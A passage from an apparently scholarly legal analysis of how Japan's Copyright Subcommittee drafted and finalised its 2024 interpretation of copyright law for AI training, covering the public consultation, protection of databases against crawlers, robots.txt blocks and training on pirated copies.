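The user who generates an infringing picture is normally the infringer, but the Subcommittee thought the company behind the system could also be liable, because Japanese courts have sometimes held businesses responsible for acts their customers physically carry out. The company is more likely to be liable if its system often produces infringing output, if it knows this is likely and does nothing to prevent it, or if it knowingly collected training data from a pirate site. Effective safeguards make liability less likely, even when a user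 deliberately asks for a copy. This test does not include the word "remarkably", so a company may be liable for matching output even if its model produces too little of it to cast doubt on the training.

The Subcommittee applied the usual rule to AI output, which can be a copyrighted work only if a person contributes creatively to the expression. A detailed prompt counts as a creative contribution if it specifies expression, but not if it contains only ideas, however long it is. Generating hundreds of versions or simply choosing the best one is not a creative contribution by itself, but checking each result and revising the instructions may be. If a person creatively retouches an AI-generated picture, copyright normally covers the retouched parts. In slides from February 2024, Okumura similarly distinguished expression that an AI generates autonomously from expression that a person creates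 with AI as a tool.

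## Databases, public comment and the final text, January 2024 onwards

The public could comment on the draft from 23 January to 12 February 2024. According to Ueno, 24,938 submissions arrived, 73 of them from organisations. For the Subcommittee's last meeting, on 29 February, the secretariat summarised the main requests in *Main Opinions Submitted on the Draft* (2024) and wrote a reply to each. The summary does not show how many people made each argument.

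### What rights holders and industry asked for

Both sides welcomed a written interpretation, but for opposite reasons. The Japan Association of New Economy (2024), a business federation, praised the draft and expected it to make collecting training data easier. The newspaper association, which had testified in October, valued it as a partial restraint on companies that collect articles without permission. Both readings had some basis, because the Subcommittee had confirmed that much AI training needs no permission but had also described cases in which it does.

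Rights holders often wanted more than an interpretation of existing law could give them. JASRAC, the newspaper association and the commercial broadcasters asked for a serious study of new legislation. Meta and the software trade group BSA (2024) considered the existing law sufficient. The secretariat promised only to keep studying the subject as court cases, technology and foreign law developed.

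A council of music organisations asked for a way to keep works out of commercial training. The secretariat replied that an owner's objection cannot by itself stop Article 30-4 from applying, because exceptions exist to allow use without the owner's consent. CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, argued that the exception probably breached the Berne Convention. The convention, the main copyright treaty, forbids exceptions that conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its author. The secretariat replied that Japan's exceptions complied, but gave little argument for this.

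The Japanese musicians' union called it a double standard that a person who uses a song once for enjoyment owes a fee, while a model must produce matches "remarkably frequently" before they count as evidence against its developer. The secretariat explained that a single match does not show what the developer intended during training. This is reasonable, since the copyright owner can still sue over that match as an infringing output. The union's complaint is stronger when the owner wants to stop the training itself.

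Industry groups mostly worried that the Subcommittee had gone too far. The Japan Deep Learning Association, Google and the AI start-up Algomatic objected that a few members with similar backgrounds had worked for only about half a year and had held no hearings on how developers build models. The objection about hearings was somewhat unfair, because a researcher from NICT, which develops language models, had testified in October. But NICT also thought the draft went too far. Some individuals complained of the opposite bias and wanted creators who opposed AI to join the panel. The secretariat pointed them to the hearings and the consultation.

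JEITA, the electronics industry association, welcomed the draft but asked for changes. The table lists some of its requests alongside others that did not concern databases or pirated copies.

| Request | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Say in the title that the document centres on generative AI | JEITA | Declined, because Article 30-4 covers AI in general |
| Reword a footnote that might suggest AI companies were liable for harm outside copyright | JEITA | Accepted |
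| Clarify a footnote about developers who look forward to enjoying a model's output | Japan Association of New Economy | Accepted |
| Define "AI developer" and "AI service provider" | AI Governance Association | Accepted |
| Explain Article 47-5 more fully | Japan Intellectual Property Association | Accepted |
| Delete the passage on remarkably frequent matches | Microsoft | Declined, because courts may infer a purpose from later events |
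| State that the proviso covers mass imitation of a creator's style | JASRAC and other groups | Declined, because most members disagreed |
| Delete the minority opinion on style | Google and others | Declined, because several members had expressed it |

BSA also asked the Subcommittee not to draw general conclusions about training from a model's later output, and received much the same reply as Microsoft. The draft already met BSA's related request that developers not risk losing the exception when users deliberately prompt for copies.

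The secretariat accepted requests to clarify the text far more readily than requests to change what developers may do, though databases were a partial exception.

### When copying a news site harms a database

Suppose a newspaper lets anyone read its articles on its website, and also sells an API through which a customer's software can fetch the paper's archive in a form ready for bulk analysis. Instead of paying for the API, an AI developer copies the articles with a crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages automatically, and trains a model on them.

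Nobody disputed that the proviso protects databases sold for analysis from developers who copy them without paying. The original 2009 exception had already excluded databases made for this purpose. But the developer in this example copies the articles from pages that the newspaper has opened to every reader, not from the database. Members argued from 20 December until the end of the deliberations about whether that makes a difference.

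The Subcommittee concluded that the proviso may apply if the copied articles, taken together, reproduce the original expression of the database. The Japan Deep Learning Association objected that collecting articles from a website is different from copying a database. The secretariat replied that the method of copying does not matter if the developer ends up with a copy of the database work.

This condition is hard to meet. The archive must be a copyrighted work, which requires creativity in selecting or arranging its contents. It must also be easy to analyse in bulk, and the newspaper must be selling it in that form. As in any other infringement claim, the developer's collection must then be similar to the database and depend on it. Ueno finds the relevant creativity in the newspaper's choice of which events to cover. On this view, a developer who copies several years of its coverage might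 reproduce that choice, but one who copies only its reports on a single football club probably would not.

The Asia Internet Coalition, which represents technology companies, doubted that news archives would qualify, because customers usually want a complete archive and a publisher that includes everything makes no creative selection. Ueno's account partly answers this serious objection, because an archive can contain everything a newspaper printed and still reflect its editors' choice of what to cover. The secretariat left the question to individual cases, as did the Subcommittee in a repeatedly revised footnote about publishers that sell licences and APIs for analysis. Ueno thinks that licensing an ordinary article database for analysis is not enough.

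BSA wanted the Subcommittee to state that an owner cannot override the exception merely by offering a licence. The secretariat did not add the statement, and replied only that the database example was long established. Still, the conditions give BSA much of what it wanted, since a newspaper cannot bring its articles under the proviso just by putting a price on them. The secretariat said that a ban on analysis in a website's terms of use does not directly change the result either, but it left open how a contract between an owner and a user relates to the exception.

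The Subcommittee also did not settle whether the proviso applies to much beyond such databases. Ueno argues that it generally should not if the earlier exception already allowed the copying. Parliament meant to widen the exception in 2018, and a committee of its upper house resolved that uses already permitted should remain so. Echi disagrees. The Recording Industry Association of Japan argued that the earlier exception had not covered most AI training, and asked the Subcommittee to stress that the proviso could protect other works too. The secretariat responded by pointing the association to the general test of harm to a work's present or future market.

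Ueno's argument is persuasive for copying, which the old exception covered. It is weaker for uses that parliament first permitted in 2018, such as giving a dataset to another company, and he accepts that the proviso might apply more broadly to those uses.

### What blocking crawlers adds

A newspaper that does not yet sell an API may still block AI crawlers with robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists the crawlers that should stay out. The file cannot stop a crawler by itself, so the block works only if the crawler's developer respects it. The Japan Association of New Economy commented that many developers already respect such files, and the Subcommittee noted in the General Understanding that some do.

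The Agency's December slides left open whether the proviso applies to a developer who evades a technical block on a newspaper's website. The Subcommittee's answer was that it may apply if the block and other facts show that the newspaper is likely to sell a database for analysis that includes the site's contents. A developer who evades the block and copies a large part of the site may then damage the future market for that database, in which case the exception would not cover the copying.

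Industry attacked this reasoning more than almost anything else in the draft:

- The Japan Deep Learning Association feared that a newspaper would only have to prove that it had blocked crawlers. The developer would then have to prove that the newspaper had no plans to sell a database, which an outsider can hardly do.
- JEITA objected that a database planned for the future does not yet exist, so nobody can compare its selection of articles with the developer's.
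- BSA said that neither case law nor research supported the inference, and that the database's owner should have to prove the planned sale.
- The Asia Internet Coalition pointed out that many websites block crawlers for security reasons.
- NICT noted that robots.txt does not record when the operator introduced a block, which could cause disputes about whether it was in place when the developer copied the site.

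The opinion posted on Meiji University's website had also used this passage as its example of the Subcommittee going too far on a hypothetical case.

The internet company LINE Yahoo asked what facts besides a block could point to a future sale, and the secretariat responded by adding the owner's past record of making or licensing such databases. It told critics that a block was only one factor and did not prove a plan to sell. It also explained that a block counts at least where the website shuts out several major AI crawlers.

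The Japan Deep Learning Association and NICT complained that a crawler cannot tell which pages belong to a protected database. The secretariat then made another addition, which said that if a website does not restrict AI crawlers, this suggests its owner is not selling the online data as a database for analysis. Developers can check for such restrictions automatically, but their absence does not guarantee that the copying is lawful.

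JEITA's objection about databases that do not yet exist did not succeed. The secretariat restated the rule without explaining how a court should compare a developer's collection with a future database. A newspaper's earlier databases might show what a future one would include, but a newspaper that has never made one would have a much weaker case.

The passage does even less for individual creators. The Japan Cartoonists Association asked for a simple system through which artists could refuse training. In response, the secretariat added that developers should publish the names of their crawlers, which websites need in order to block them, and that owners should announce existing and planned databases. This makes it easier for an illustrator to block a crawler, but if she has no plans for a database and a developer ignores her block, this part of the proviso does not help her. The Japan Intellectual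 Property Association criticised the draft on this point, because an owner's refusal would count only if the owner made a database.

Universal Music wanted similar protection wherever owners license their songs or plan to. The secretariat replied that licensing songs to listeners is not enough, because the example concerns the market for data to analyse.

### Harm to the database but not to each article

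Even if the newspaper wins, it wins only as the owner of the database. Suppose a freelance columnist kept the copyright in one of the copied articles. The developer may have deprived the newspaper of a customer for its archive, but it has not harmed the market for that column in the same way. The columnist therefore cannot use the damage to the database to claim infringement of her own copyright, and neither can the newspaper for the individual articles it owns.

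A developer that copies only a few articles does not reproduce the database, so the paid API makes no difference. If a crawler is likely to copy enough to reproduce the database, Ueno thinks the newspaper could ask a court to stop it before it finishes.

Ueno and Yukihiro Miwa, a copyright specialist at the Agency, had both addressed this distinction at the sixth meeting, but the draft of 29 February left it out of the passage on evading a block. A reader could have concluded that a developer who evades a block loses the exception for everything it copies. Ueno raised the problem repeatedly, and the final text specifies that the proviso applies "in relation to the relevant database work". A footnote adds that copying which harms the future market for the database does not thereby harm the market for the individual works in it. Ueno attaches some weight to the footnote's label, which presents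 the statement as a point made in the discussion and not merely as one member's opinion.

### Knowingly training on pirated copies

The December slides also raised the question of whether training on pirated copies falls under the proviso. In the consultation, both sides asked for a clear answer. The recording industry, the Japan Video Software Association and a group of anti-piracy lawyers wanted the exception not to cover training where a developer knew, or should have known, that a website offered pirated copies. The Japan Deep Learning Association and Algomatic wanted the Subcommittee to state that the proviso does not apply to training on pirated copies.

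The secretariat adopted neither the recording industry's position nor the Japan Deep Learning Association's. It told both that the passage was meant to make people who collect training data aware of their legal risks. If a company trains a model on manga from a website it knows to be pirated, the Subcommittee's approach does not establish whether the training copies infringe copyright for that reason alone.

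The company still takes a risk, because its knowing use of the pirate site counts against it if a user later obtains an infringing picture. The Japan Deep Learning Association argued that this went beyond interpreting existing law. The secretariat answered that, given the case law, it could hardly say courts would always ignore such conduct. It added that collecting data in a way that encourages piracy might sometimes amount to assisting infringement.

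In the draft, the Subcommittee had also urged companies to strictly refrain from collecting data from websites they know to carry infringing copies. The Japan Intellectual Property Association worried about how broadly this applied, because a social media post that quotes too much of a novel is also an infringing copy, and any company that collects data from the open web knows it will collect some such posts. The association suggested that the government legislate if it wanted to stop companies from using malicious websites.

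The secretariat said rights holders should tell developers about known pirate sites in advance so that developers could exclude them. This works better for websites devoted to piracy than for scattered infringing posts. JEITA warned that handling many notices could burden developers, and wanted any duty to apply only to training done after a notice. The secretariat did not set that limit, and it did not promise rights holders that training after a notice would fall under the proviso.

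### Adoption and the Agency's later advice

The seventh and last meeting was held on 29 February. Members returned to the database passage and the dispute over imitated style. Momii, speaking for the secretariat, suggested keeping the word "draft" in the title even at this final stage. Ueno connects the suggestion with the document's provisional nature. The word would have made that status obvious, but it might also have left readers wondering whether another version was coming soon. The General Understanding was published on 15 March without "draft" in its title.

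Four days later, the Agency reported the result to the Copyright Subdivision, where Makiko Takabe gave a different view of information analysis. According to SOFTIC, the Agency described the document as a refinement of how to read existing law. The secretariat had said much the same to companies that feared a departure from earlier interpretations. The description fits the parts that restate settled principles better than it fits the passage on future databases, where the Subcommittee had to go into much more detail than the Agency's earlier example did.

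Several groups, including the Japan Association of New Economy and the Japan Cartoonists Association, had asked for simpler guidance once the text was final. On 31 July 2024, the Copyright Division issued the *Checklist and Guidance on AI and Copyright*, which sets out desirable precautions for each group involved with generative AI and ways for rights holders to protect and enforce their rights. It draws on the General Understanding, the government's guidelines for AI businesses, and the interim report of the Cabinet Office's study group.

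Ueno objected to the Copyright Division's advice that rights holders could "legally prevent unauthorized AI training" on works they publish online by ensuring that someone sells a collection including those works as a database for AI training. Suppose an illustrator follows this advice and licenses twenty drawings to a company that sells a large training dataset. A developer then copies the same drawings from her website. Under the General Understanding, the sale of the dataset does not let her use her copyright in the drawings to stop the developer. The dataset's owner might have a claim, but only if the developer had copied enough to reproduce the dataset's creative selection or arrangement.

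Ueno's objection follows directly from the words added after 29 February, which were meant to stop readers from confusing a database with the works inside it. Less than five months after publication, the Agency's own guidance had made that confusion likely again.
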